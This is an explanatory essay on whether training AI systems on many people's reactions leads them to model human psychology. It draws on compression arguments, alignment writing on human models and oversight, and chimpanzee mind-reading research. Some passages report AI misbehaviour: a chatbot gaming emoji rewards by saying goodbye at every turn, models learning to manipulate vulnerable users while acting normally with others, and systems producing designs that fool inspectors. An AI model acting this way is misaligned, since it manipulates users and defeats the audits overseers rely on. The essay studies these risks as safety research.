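# Does training an AI system to influence many different people make it model human psychology?

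## What the argument claims and why it matters

Many AI systems learn from people's responses, such as clicks on ads, watch time on videos, and ratings and emoji reactions to chatbot replies. According to the compression argument, a system trained this way to succeed with many kinds of people in many situations will tend to acquire a general model of human psychology, because one general model takes less space to write down than a separate trick for every kind of person. This claim is part of the theory of machine learning, but it also matters for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm, because some researchers there have proposed building advanced systems with as little knowledge of people as possible.

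### A policy that sends messages

Suppose a company wants people to accept offers such as a trial newspaper subscription, a flu vaccination or a switch to another electricity supplier. It builds a program that receives the offer and a short record about one person (age, town, past purchases, perhaps their last message to customer service) and picks a message to send. The program's only feedback is whether the person accepts or declines. The company gives it no facts about psychology, such as that people distrust strangers, fear losses or copy their neighbours.

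Engineers call the rule that turns the record and the offer into a message the policy. In a neural network the policy depends on a large set of numbers, the weights. The reward is the number that training tries to raise, in this case 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal. The weights start at random, so the first messages are arbitrary, and gradient descent then changes the weights in small steps that lower an error or, as here, raise a reward. A common form of the step is

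θ ← θ + η (r − b) ∇ log π(m | x)

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the record and the offer, m for the message, and π(m | x) for the probability that the policy sends m when it receives x. The reward is r, the average acceptance rate so far is b, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The term ∇ log π(m | x) is the direction to move the weights to make the same message more likely. If one person in twenty accepts, b is 0.05. An acceptance then pushes the weights towards the message with a strength of 0.95, and a refusal pushes them away from it with a strength of 0.05.

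The formula has no term for psychology. The step adjusts the weights to raise acceptances, and very different weights may raise them equally. Two policies can send identical messages to everyone in the training data but different messages to a new person. Which policy training produces depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

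Meta has built systems close to this example. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one. The researchers took past Facebook ads that differed only in their wording and marked the version with more clicks per view as the better one. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that scores a text by its likely appeal, and then adjusted a language model to write texts with high scores. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, the click rate was about 3.3 per cent with this model, compared with about 3.1 per cent with a model that had only imitated good ads. But the reward model scored each text for its audience as a whole, so the training did not reward tailoring a text to an individual reader.

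Chatbots are closer to the case the argument describes, because each reply can depend on what the user has just written. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a chatbot for replies likely to receive a heart emoji, a reaction that users gave to about one message in a thousand. They kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and the version with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them. How to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning (training by reward) is still an open research question, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbots in commercial use.

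### Four things the policy might contain

If the company's training works and acceptances double, we still can't tell from the increase alone what the network has learned. It helps to imagine how the policy would treat someone unlike anyone in its training data, such as a retired night nurse who has declined every offer for a year and who wrote last week that her brother had lost his savings to a caller posing as his bank.

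The policy might contain a universal trick, a single tactic that works on most people without telling them apart. For example, it might add "offer ends tonight" to every message, including those to the nurse. She will probably decline, but if people like her are rare, this barely lowers the average. The chatbot of Han and colleagues picked up a small trick like this. In its training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.8 per cent in the most strongly trained version, which in some conversations said goodbye at every turn while the user kept writing.

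A patchwork of tricks is a set of separate rules, each tied to one kind of person or situation, with no shared account of why they work. People over 65 get a message with a helpline number, people who have complained about prices get the discount first, and people due a vaccination get the address of the nearest clinic. The nurse gets whatever her record triggers. If two rules conflict in her case, the patchwork has no way to decide between them, and a rule that worked on older people for newspapers may not work for electricity.

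A network with a general psychology has shared internal machinery that predicts how different people will react from a few facts about each person and situation. It might estimate from the nurse's record how much she trusts strangers and how serious a mistake would seem to her, then use those estimates for every offer. Whether the offer is a newspaper or an electricity contract, the policy would drop the deadline from her message because a deadline looks like fraud to her. It could do this even though no earlier customer had her history.

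A human simulator is one kind of general model of human psychology. It predicts the nurse's response by simulating her reasoning: she reads the message, remembers her brother's phone call, wonders who is writing and decides to ask her daughter first. The policy uses the outcome as its prediction, and tries another message if the outcome is a refusal.

A general psychology need not work this way. Imagine a network that estimates four quantities for each person and offer (benefit, trust, effort and risk) and computes the chance of acceptance as

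p = σ(benefit + trust − effort − risk)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula covers new people and new offers, which makes it general, and it contains no step that resembles anyone's thinking. Insurers predict accidents in much the same spirit without simulating drivers. So even if training on varied people does favour a general psychology, a further step is needed before anyone can conclude that it favours a simulator: someone would have to show that running a stand-in for a person's reasoning is the cheapest way to reach the accuracy that the reward demands. That is more plausible for long conversations, in which people raise objections and change their minds, than for a yes or no to a single message.

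The term "human simulator" has a narrower use in research on honest question-answering. *Prizes for ELK proposals* discusses eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. The worry is that a system trained to answer questions will feed its observations into a model of how a human understands the world, then give the answer the human would reach. The hope is that it will instead translate its own knowledge directly into human terms.

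If a policy treats people differently, it isn't using one trick on everyone, but it could be using either a general model of human psychology or a patchwork of narrower rules. The talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* describes language models that the speaker and his colleagues trained to get a thumbs-up from users. The models learned to manipulate the most vulnerable users and behave normally with everyone else. A general model of psychology could produce that pattern, but so could two rules, one for users who show certain signs of vulnerability and one for the rest. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the models on users whose vulnerability shows in ways that were absent from training.

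### Why researchers asked the question

The concern comes partly from manipulation that nobody intended. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) pointed out that a system can learn to manipulate people when its designers optimise it for approval, clicks or watch time, because manipulation is one way to get them.

In 2019, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, began a more radical line of thought with *Thoughts on Human Models*. They urged safety researchers to put more work into advanced AI that does not model people at all. They used "human models" broadly, to cover everything from learned representations of human values to an accurate predictor of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. A message policy that had learned a general model of human psychology would clearly count.

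Kumar and Garrabrant's leading reason is that audits become less reliable when an AI system models the people inspecting its work. Suppose engineers ask a system to design a city's transport network, and they inspect its designs for invented cities before trusting it with a real one. In a made-up example, a system that knows nothing about its inspectors produces 30 good designs in a hundred, all of which look good, and 5 bad ones that look good by luck. A design that passes inspection then has a 30/35, or 86 per cent, probability of being good. A system that models its inspectors might produce the same 30 good designs and 45 bad ones that suit the inspectors' taste, which lowers the probability to 30/75, or 40 per cent. Kumar and Garrabrant argued that a human model raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement meant to check them, where mutual information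 measures how much can be learned about one thing from another. They compared this to a student who prepares from past exam papers, whose score becomes a less and less reliable measure of how well they know the subject.

Kumar and Garrabrant granted that a system without human models can still produce designs that fool people, because engineers who keep adjusting it until its designs pass inspection are also selecting for designs that fool them. They thought this selection pressure was weaker because it acts only when people revise the system, whereas a system with a human model can search for pleasing designs every time it runs.

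Manipulation was their other practical worry. A system that hides its activity or breaks into a computer benefits from knowing which mistakes people make and what they overlook. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they wrote, and they feared that an ordinary bug might turn modelling into manipulation. More speculatively, they warned of "mind crime", the mistreatment of simulated beings that can suffer, and of subsystems that pursue goals of their own. These two dangers depend more heavily on the system simulating something human-like, whereas accurate general knowledge of psychology, without any simulation, would be enough to raise the worries about audits and manipulation.

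Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that human models are hard to avoid. Under the heading "Implicit Human Models", they observed that even tasks that seem unrelated to people contain some information about them. A transport network exists for human passengers, so it is hard even to specify the task without modelling them, and an abstract puzzle contains traces of whoever designed it. They still thought the choice of training data could make human models less likely. In their view, an AI trained in a virtual world generated by a program was much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by humans.

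Garrabrant discussed the matter again in February 2021 with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and Bensinger (2021) published an edited transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. By then, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human modeling had shifted to oversight. He thought that with twenty years of effort, researchers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. But he had no hope that they could tell whether a system thinking about people is trying to manipulate them or doing its work legitimately. He therefore thought it would be easier to forbid systems from thinking about people at all.

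Shah was more hopeful about oversight, though he agreed that tasks close to manipulation make it harder. He proposed scoring how much a system models humans from 0 to 10, and argued that the score depends mainly on the task and much less on where the feedback comes from. On this view, people can train a physics system with their own feedback without teaching it much about themselves. Garrabrant objected that such training also asks people to judge how the system reached its answer, and that these judgements reveal a lot about the people who make them. Shah accepted this for physics, where he guessed that feedback on the process might increase the information about humans tenfold, a figure he said he had made up. For sales and marketing he put the increase at about one per cent, because the task is already about people. He thought it worthwhile to steer AI towards physics and engineering and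 away from sales, but he would not give up human oversight to keep systems ignorant of humans.

The company's message policy is a marketing system that gets feedback only on results. Shah's remark that results can be fairly independent of humans doesn't apply here, because each result is a person's reaction. If the compression argument is right, this is a problem for any plan that relies on withholding data. Even if the company left out every book, film and forum post, started from random weights, and supplied only bare records and answers, the system would still tend to form a general model of human psychology, because that would be the shortest way to explain who accepts what. To prevent this, the company would have to change the task or the reward. If the argument is wrong, controlling the data might work even for systems that deal with the public all day. Paul Christiano, another alignment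 researcher, discussed hiding facts about humans from AI systems in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, and had reservations about the idea.

### The argument and the objections to it

According to the argument, a policy that earns a high reward from many kinds of people in many situations must somehow predict how they will react. A general model of human psychology takes fewer bits to write down than a collection of special-case rules that predicts equally well, because the collection needs more rules for each new kind of person and situation. Gradient descent tends to find short solutions, so training on the reactions of varied people will tend to produce a general model of human psychology.

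There are three objections to the argument. First, shallow tricks may be enough, because if a few tactics work on nearly everyone, a policy can get almost all the available reward without telling people apart. Second, training may not favour short solutions. In that case, gradient descent would produce a long patchwork of rules that it reaches easily, rather than a compact model of human psychology that it seldom reaches. Third, human responses may carry too little information, since a yes or a no conveys at most one bit and people often answer for reasons unrelated to the message.

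## Why one psychology can be shorter than many tricks

Two policies can send the same messages and still differ greatly in how much space they take to write down. The minimum description length principle, a rule from statistics for choosing between explanations of the same data, measures that space in bits. One bit settles one yes-or-no choice, so 20 bits are enough to pick a message from a list of about a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). The principle favours the policy with the lowest total:

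total cost = bits for the policy + bits for its errors

Without a penalty for errors, an empty policy would score best. The penalty for the policy's length is the only reason to prefer a short rule to a memorised answer for every customer.

### Counting the bits

Suppose the company that sends offers deals with N kinds of people in C situations, where a situation is an offer together with its circumstances. Suppose also that every combination of person and situation has its own best message. A patchwork of tricks stores all these messages separately. If one message takes r bits, then

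patchwork = N × C × r

A general psychology stores its shared machinery once, at a cost of M bits. It also needs k bits to describe each kind of person and c bits to describe each situation:

general psychology = M + N × k + C × c

The k bits might record five traits, such as trust and caution, at ten bits each. The machinery combines these traits with the offer's features to produce a message.

Each new kind of customer the company meets adds C × r bits to the patchwork, which needs a message for that kind of customer in every situation, but only k bits to the general psychology.

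To illustrate when one psychology becomes shorter than many tricks, we can use invented numbers. Let r be 20, k and c both be 50, and M be 1,000,000, about the size of a plain text file of 20,000 words.

| Kinds of people | Situations | Patchwork (bits) | General psychology (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 200,000 | 1,010,000 |
| 227 | 227 | 1,030,580 | 1,022,700 |
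| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 10 | 6,670 | 1,334,000 | 1,334,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 40,000,000 | 51,000,100 |

When the number of kinds of people (N) equals the number of situations (C), the general psychology is shorter once 20N² exceeds 1,000,000 + 100N, which first happens at 227 of each. If people fall into only 10 kinds, each extra situation adds 200 bits to the patchwork and 50 to the general psychology. This difference offsets the machinery at 6,670 situations, and beyond that the general psychology is shorter. With only two kinds of people, each extra situation adds 40 bits to the patchwork and 50 to the general psychology, so the general psychology never becomes shorter.

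The number of people matters only insofar as it adds effective variety. A million customers who fall into ten kinds count as ten. Two groups that look very different, such as pensioners and students, count as one kind if the same messages work best on both in every situation. The range of possible messages matters too. If the company could only choose between two messages, r would be 1, and one psychology would become shorter than many tricks at 1,052 kinds and 1,052 situations, instead of 227 of each.

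The least certain number is M, because nobody knows how many bits a workable human psychology takes. But the tipping point grows only roughly with the square root of M. If the machinery took a hundred million bits, the tipping point would be about 2,240 kinds and situations, ten times as many as before. If it took only a thousand bits, which might be enough for a formula like the one that added benefit and trust and subtracted effort and risk, the tipping point would be just over ten. If such a simple psychology predicted people well enough, it would give a shorter description than either the million-bit version or the patchwork. Pressure for short descriptions therefore favours the smallest shared machinery that predicts people well enough.

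The table assumes that both policies always choose the best message. One way to correct an error is to name the combination of kind and situation where it occurs and supply the right message. With 227 kinds and 227 situations there are 51,529 combinations, so naming one takes 16 bits, and the message takes another 20. If the general psychology got one combination in ten wrong, correcting the errors at 36 bits each would raise the tipping point from 227 to 250.

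A universal trick also belongs in the comparison if its errors can be listed as exceptions. Suppose one message is the best choice in 95 per cent of the 51,529 combinations. The message takes 20 bits and the list of exceptions about 92,700, so the whole policy is less than a tenth of the length of either competitor. The general psychology would be shorter only if people needed such different treatment that the trick failed in more than about 55 per cent of combinations.

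### Turning predictions into messages

A psychology predicts reactions, but the company needs a message to send. Storing the best message for every combination would make the policy as long as the patchwork again. A shorter policy can search instead, by drafting many messages, predicting how the customer would react to each, and sending the one with the best predicted reaction. A program for this loop might take a few thousand bits, which is small compared with a million.

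The loop saves space but takes more time. If each prediction takes a thousandth of a second, trying all of the million or so possible messages takes about 17 minutes per customer, whereas a patchwork finds its stored message almost at once. The policy could instead try only a hundred drafts in a tenth of a second, but then it would need extra machinery to write promising ones.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, examined when training produces a network that runs its own search, which they called a mesa-optimizer. They expected a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimizers. They expected a penalty on running time to work against them, because training would do the work in advance and store the results as rules of thumb. On this reasoning, a company that demands instant replies pushes its policy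 towards stored tricks, even if the tricks take more space. That pressure is weaker if the policy can save intermediate results, and a chatbot that writes out its reasoning before replying can do something like this. A policy could also combine the two, using stored messages for common cases and a search for unusual ones. Its answers to ordinary customers would then look like a collection of separate tricks, even though the policy contained a general model of psychology.

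Search also explains why a policy would need a psychology. A chess program can work out what a move does from the rules of chess, but there are no such rules for what customers do when they read a message. A policy that searches over messages therefore has to contain a predictor of people.

### How diverse tasks favour compressed policies

Hubinger and colleagues argued more generally that training methods tend to favour simpler solutions. When a task requires complicated behaviour, training therefore favours a compressed policy, which uses general features of the task instead of memorising an output for every input. In their example, a list of every turn needed to leave a long maze is long, while a program that can solve any maze is fairly short. If training favours short programs strongly enough, it might produce the general solver even though the network has seen only one maze.

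The maze example implies that the compression argument depends on how much distinct behaviour the task requires. Variety among people is a convenient source of such behaviour, but one person could also make the list of tricks long if the policy had to hold thousands of different conversations with her and each called for a different reply.

Compression also requires regularities in the data. Chess and Go have vast numbers of positions, yet a single strategy, searching ahead with good rules of thumb, works across all of them. Hubinger and colleagues contrasted this with a network trained to classify random noise, where the answers share no pattern and the network can only memorise them. If people's reactions to messages were like noise, a general psychology could not predict them, however many kinds of people there were.

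They also built a small mathematical model of the effect of diversity. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies or actions still under consideration. An environment has N instances, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning the network's behaviour for each instance, or it can spend f(x) of them on giving the network the ability to do x bits of search whenever it acts. The tuning has to be divided among all N instances, but the search is available in full in every one. Each instance therefore receives

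(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training, in the model, selects the x that makes this sum as large as possible.

As a made-up example, suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is 10x². With 20 instances, tuning alone gives each instance 500 bits, and the best amount of search raises this only to 500.5. With 400 instances, tuning alone gives each instance 25 bits. If training instead uses 4,000 bits for a search ability of 20, the remaining 6,000 bits add 15 per instance, for a total of 35 bits each.

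Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with questionable assumptions. For the company's customers, the most questionable assumption is that every instance needs a completely different policy, which rules out universal tricks. The model also assumes that the resources needed to build the search don't depend on N. That is reasonable for the search loop itself, but a predictor of people might well have to be larger when the people are more varied.

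"Risks from Learned Optimization", co-written by Garrabrant, who had warned against human models that same year, also suggests that a network that reasons about humans has to reason about beings who pursue goals. The network could then reuse the same machinery to pursue goals itself. The paper adds that predicting human behaviour might even require running a process similar to human judgement, "complete with internal motives", which would be a human simulator. But this reasoning starts with a network that already models people, whereas the compression argument has to explain why a network would come to model them.

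### What varied judges would teach a capable system

In Cold Takes' *Appendices*, a 2022 supplement to her essay on how AI might take over, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra imagined a company that trains a powerful system called Alex on diverse tasks with human feedback. One hope is that feedback from very different people would make Alex honest. Each person has different biases and gaps in knowledge, so a trick that exploits one person's weakness would fail on the next, and only honesty would please everyone.

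A small experiment that Cotra described gives the hope some support. An agent that learned to collect gems in a maze, where all the gems were yellow, went on to seek yellow objects instead of gems. Cotra thought it would more likely have learned to seek gems if they had come in many colours. But she doubted that varied training would also work for a system that understands its situation. Alex could pick up cues about the "general kind of person" likely to judge its work, then guess that person's knowledge, politics and biases. Still, she granted that Alex might manipulate less when it couldn't tell whether a conservative or a liberal was judging.

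Cotra also thought diversity could make matters worse. A system loses little by following simple rules that worked before when its tasks are similar, but when they are very diverse and many are tricky, it is less likely to be able to memorise rules that cover them all. Working out how to earn the reward in each situation then becomes more useful, and this advantage grows with the share of situations unlike anything the system has seen.

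This is close to the compression argument, with two differences. First, Alex already knows a lot about people when the varied judges arrive, so the example is about how it uses a model of human psychology and leaves open how it acquired one. Second, Cotra expected tactics such as flattery, which she called "fairly universal", to keep working across the varied judges. A system could therefore meet thousands of different judges and still get much of its reward from one trick.

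Hubinger and colleagues link diverse tasks to compressed policies, and Cotra's discussion on Cold Takes explains why varied judges reward guesses about what kind of person is judging. Because these guesses are useful in many situations, a policy that relies on them can take fewer bits to describe than one that stores a separate trick for each situation, so compression can favor it.

### The same argument about chimpanzees

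Psychologists who study animals have debated a similar idea for decades. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute to others mental states such as wanting or knowing. A chimpanzee that seems to understand what a rival can see may only have learned how the rival's posture and position predict its next move. Researchers call understanding what the rival sees mind-reading, and predicting its moves from such cues behaviour-reading.

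Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, treated mind-reading as a special kind of behaviour-reading, since nobody observes minds directly, and asked at what point one becomes the other. His answer involved intervening variables, internal states that stand between what an animal observes and what it does. According to Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*, Whiten concluded that such variables represent complicated networks of stimuli and responses more compactly than direct links do.

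Suppose a chimpanzee can observe three cues: a rival is facing some food, nothing blocks the rival's view, and the rival was present when a keeper hid the food. It has three responses: leave the food alone, wait for the rival to go, and keep quiet. Linking every cue directly to every response takes 3 × 3 = 9 links. If the cues instead feed one variable, "the rival knows about the food", and that variable controls the responses, it takes only 3 + 3 = 6. As in the company example, the numbers are added instead of multiplied, so ten cues and ten responses need 20 links rather than 100.

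Six links can't represent every pattern of responses that nine can. With nine links, a barrier could make the chimpanzee less inclined to wait without affecting how quiet it keeps. With a single variable between the cues and the responses, every cue shifts the three responses in the same proportions. The six links can therefore replace the nine without losing accuracy only if the cues have a common meaning. Likewise, the company can replace many rules with one estimate of distrust only if a past fraud, a suspicious reply and a refusal to give a phone number all call for similar changes to the message.

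Researchers have applied this argument to experiments on competition for food. Brian Hare, Josep Call and colleagues released a low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee into a room with two pieces of food, one in the open and one that a barrier hid from the high-ranking animal. The low-ranking chimpanzee preferred the hidden piece, but not when the barrier was transparent. Alicia Melis and colleagues later found that chimpanzees stealing food from a human preferred to reach through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one. Michael Tomasello and Call argued in 2006 that behaviour-reading requires a different rule for almost every such experiment, whereas an understanding of seeing covers them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) cites a 2013 count of at least nine such rules.

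Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk (2003) argued in *Chimpanzee minds* that chimpanzees surely form concepts about regularities in behaviour, and that adding mental states brings no "economy of expression". They later explained that an animal that reads minds has to recognise all the same postures, barriers and glances as one that reads only behaviour, and then infer a mental state.

Fitzpatrick, in *The Primate Mindreading Controversy*, pointed out that the two sides meant different kinds of simplicity. Tomasello and Call wanted one concept in place of many separate rules, while Povinelli and Vonk wanted fewer kinds of things for the animal to represent. Fitzpatrick found the case for the single concept quite plausible and the criticism of it misguided. Description length measures both kinds of simplicity in bits. Both accounts need the same bits for recognising postures and barriers, so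 these cancel out. The concept of seeing adds bits but removes the need for the rules it replaces. Nine rules at 20 bits each take 180 bits, so a concept that takes more than that isn't worth having for nine experiments, though it might be for an animal that lives among rivals all its life.

The philosopher Elliott Sober looked for a test that would not depend on intuitions about simplicity. *Black box inference* (1998) sets out a procedure for comparing models with and without intervening variables, and applies it to theory of mind in chimpanzees. *Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews, 2016) describes an experiment that Sober proposed in a later book. Chimpanzees would choose between an opaque and a transparent tunnel, then between a quiet and a noisy trapdoor. The tunnels differ in what a competitor can see, and the trapdoors in what it can hear. If a chimpanzee used a separate rule for each,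 its two choices would be unrelated, but if it thought "the competitor will notice me", it would have the same reason for both choices and they would be related.

Suppose 60 of 100 chimpanzees choose the opaque tunnel and 60 choose the quiet trapdoor. If the rules are separate, about 36 should make both choices, because 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36. A shared variable should push the number higher, up to a maximum of 60. Engineers could run the same test on a message policy. They could check whether it tends to drop the deadline from a newspaper offer for the same customers for whom it adds a helpline number to an electricity contract, after allowing for surface features of their records.

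Andrews objected that a shared variable need not concern minds. Detection, for example, doesn't require thought, since litmus paper detects acid. A chimpanzee could have learned that it gets to eat when rivals don't detect it, whether it is behind a rock or silent. It would then choose both the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor, as a mind-reader would. Hayley Clatterbuck, another philosopher, argued that statistical methods for choosing between models show why a model with intervening variables can be better, but don't provide a way to test whether an animal has such variables.

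Derek Penn and Povinelli argued for the behaviour-reading side in 2007. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their view that chimpanzees do something sophisticated when they follow a line of gaze from a rival's eyes to an object or obstacle, but that a rule about lines and obstacles explains it without any idea of seeing. In a passage that Andrews quotes, however, they accepted that an animal would be using a mental variable if it grouped outwardly different behaviours together because the same mental state produces them. Andrews thought that this left little to disagree about. She argued that if a variable organises an animal's responses as a mental state would, its existence matters more than its exact content. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* likewise describes Whiten's intervening variable as the closest thing to a criterion that both sides could accept.

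The same dispute applies to the message policy. Training might produce an internal number that rises when a customer has lost money to fraud, asks who is writing or refuses to give a phone number. Engineers could disagree about whether to call this number distrust or a summary of signs that precede refusals. Either way, the policy would be using one shared variable for many different cases, as a general psychology does.

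A sudden change of cue can reveal whether such shared machinery exists. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) describes a 1990 experiment in which two chimpanzees learned to trust one trainer's pointing over another's. The first trainer had been in the room when someone hid food under one of four cups, and the second had come in afterwards. Then the researchers kept both trainers in the room but put a bag over the second one's head. Over 30 trials, the chimpanzees preferred the trainer who could see, but in the first five they did no better than chance, which an average over all 30 would hide. The chimpanzees had probably learned "trust the one who was present" and then, separately, "trust the one without a bag". A policy with a general psychology should handle a new sign of distrust the first time it appears, whereas a patchwork of separate tricks needs more training.

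The animal research is weak evidence that a varied social life produces mind-reading. Heyes found that some 35 years of research had produced no consensus that any animal attributes any mental state, and noted that Whiten himself had begun to express doubts. Ten years later, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still described an impasse, although chimpanzees and ravens had by then passed tests that sceptics had proposed. It added that simple neural networks had passed some of the demanding tests, which casts further doubt on the idea that passing them requires a concept of belief.

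### Six premises

The compression argument depends on six premises. If they were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six hold would be only 26 per cent, but they are not independent. Theorems that link broad competence to an internal model offer another route to the same conclusion and may not need all six premises.

1. The best action varies across people and situations. If one message is the best choice for nearly everyone, a universal trick with a short list of exceptions takes fewer bits than any psychology.

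2. The variation has a compact structure. A few facts about a person must be enough to predict that person's reactions in many situations. If people were as unpredictable as noise, or if every combination of person and offer were a special case, a policy could only memorise.

3. Training rewards the policy for covering the variation. Suppose one customer in 10,000 resembles the retired nurse, and a better model of such people would double their acceptance rate from 5 to 10 per cent. The company would gain five acceptances per million messages, which is a very faint signal. Variety that exists among customers but barely affects the reward adds little to N.

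4. The learner prefers short solutions and can reach them. Lack of space alone won't force a modern network to compress. A billion weights of 16 bits each could in principle hold 800 million messages of 20 bits, enough for a patchwork that covers 28,000 kinds of people in 28,000 situations. The preference for short solutions has to come from the training method or the design of the network, and researchers have measured such a bias towards simplicity in some settings. Even then, the short solution has to be reachable. As Hubinger and colleagues explained, gradient descent can miss an excellent solution if the half-built versions along the way perform badly. A psychology that predicts nothing until most of its parts are in place would be hard to reach, while a patchwork improves with every rule.

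5. The data are sufficient. At no more than one bit per answer, machinery that takes a million bits needs at least a million answers to pay for itself, and many more if most answers are predictable anyway.

6. The short solution is a psychology. Shared machinery might instead describe the offers, for example by learning which discounts are large, and hold very little about the people who receive them. It might also consist of a few fitted numbers per customer and a rule for multiplying them, as in many systems that recommend films. Whether numbers like these amount to a psychology depends on how far they carry over to new people and new kinds of offer.

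## Theorems that link broad competence to an internal model

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a policy must contain information about whatever it acts on if it succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks, however it was trained. These proofs don't assume that gradient descent prefers short solutions, but they do require other conditions, only some of which hold for a company that sends messages to customers.

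### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must share the structure of the system it regulates. They concluded that designing a good regulator requires making a model of that system.

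In Conant and Ashby's setup, a regulator sees the random state of a system and responds, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The regulator is successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and simple if it never randomises unnecessarily. Suppose the company's policy could see a customer's exact state of mind, and tossed a coin between a message she would accept and one she would refuse. If acceptances are more common than refusals among all customers, always sending her the first message would make outcomes more predictable. If refusals are more common, always sending the second would. Tossing a coin between two messages with the same outcome wouldn't make outcomes less predictable, but a simple policy wouldn't do it. A successful and simple policy therefore always answers the same state with the same message, and Conant and Ashby counted any such fixed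 rule as a model.

A policy that sends "offer ends tonight" to everyone also follows a fixed rule, so it counts as a model of people even though it holds no information about them. A policy so rude that every customer refuses counts too, because its outcomes are perfectly predictable. The proof also assumes the regulator fully knows the system's state, so the regulator never has to infer anything. Wentworth (2021) wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the original paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper".

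Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that covers every successful regulator, including those that see only part of their environment. They consider the combinations of regulator state and environment state from which the regulator never fails. For each regulator state, an observer can list the environment states that occur with it in these combinations and treat the list as the regulator's belief. They proved that these beliefs always change consistently as the regulator acts and receives new information. But the model may be trivial. The theorem covers even a doorstop, which has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. A detective eliminating suspects is at the other extreme, because each clue changes the detective's state in a way that matters for the next step. A policy that sends everyone the same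 message resembles the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues add that the beliefs depend as much on the observer's interpretation as on the system, so a different observer could attribute different ones.

### A memory that has to describe the person

Wentworth repaired the theorem by making the regulator remember something before it learns what the memory is for. In the company's case, the policy first receives a customer's record. It writes a note and loses the record. Later it learns which offer to send, and it must choose a message using only the note and the offer. Wentworth's result requires four conditions:

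- The policy makes the best possible choices.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, so the policy has to carry some of it forward.
- Memory is costly, so the note holds as little information as the best choices allow.
- The later information can select many different tasks. Whenever two records imply different probabilities for the customer's state, there is at least one offer for which the best message differs.

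Under these conditions, the note must encode the posterior over the system's state, which is the probability of each possible state given the early information.

The proof has two parts. If two records imply the same posterior, the best message is the same for both customers for every possible offer, so separate notes would waste memory. If two records imply different posteriors, the best messages differ for at least one offer. That offer might still come, so the policy has to write different notes. Notes and posteriors therefore match one to one, although the notes can be in any code.

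In this invented example, every customer is either trusting or wary, and the record gives only the probability w that she is wary. The company has two messages, one with a deadline and one with a helpline number. The table shows how often each kind of customer accepts.

| Offer | Deadline: trusting | Deadline: wary | Helpline: trusting | Helpline: wary | Helpline is better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
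| Newspaper | 12% | 2% | 8% | 6% | w is above 0.5 |
| Electricity | 10% | 0% | 9% | 4% | w is above 0.2 |
| Vaccination | 20% | 5% | 30% | 15% | always |

For the newspaper, the expected acceptance rate is 12 − 10w per cent with the deadline and 8 − 2w per cent with the helpline, and the two are equal at a tipping point of w = 0.5. A company that sells only newspapers needs a one-bit note that records whether w is above or below 0.5. If it also sells electricity, the note has to separate three ranges of w. Twenty offers with different tipping points would require the note to separate 21 ranges. The note must record w exactly only if a tipping point lies between every two values of w that occur.

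For vaccinations, the helpline message is better for both trusting and wary customers. If the company made no other offer, the policy would need no note, even though trusting customers accept twice as often as wary ones. The policy has to record differences in how people react, even large ones, only where they change which message is best.

The theorem limits the size of the note but doesn't constrain the rest of the policy. The rule that turns records into notes could be a table with a separate entry for every record, and that table could be as long as any patchwork of tricks.

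*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* raises the related objection that a policy has to model only what affects its reward. A commenter on the post, apparently Wentworth, fully endorses this view of the original theorem and "at least somewhat" endorses it for the repaired version.

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a bound in 2004 that requires neither perfect choices nor a small memory. It relates how much control a policy exerts to how much information it uses:

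ΔH ≤ ΔH(blind) + I(X; A)

Here X is the state of the environment before the policy acts, and A is the action. ΔH is the drop in uncertainty about the environment, in bits, from before the action to after it. ΔH(blind) is the largest drop that any policy could achieve without information about X, and I(X; A) is the mutual information between the state and the action.

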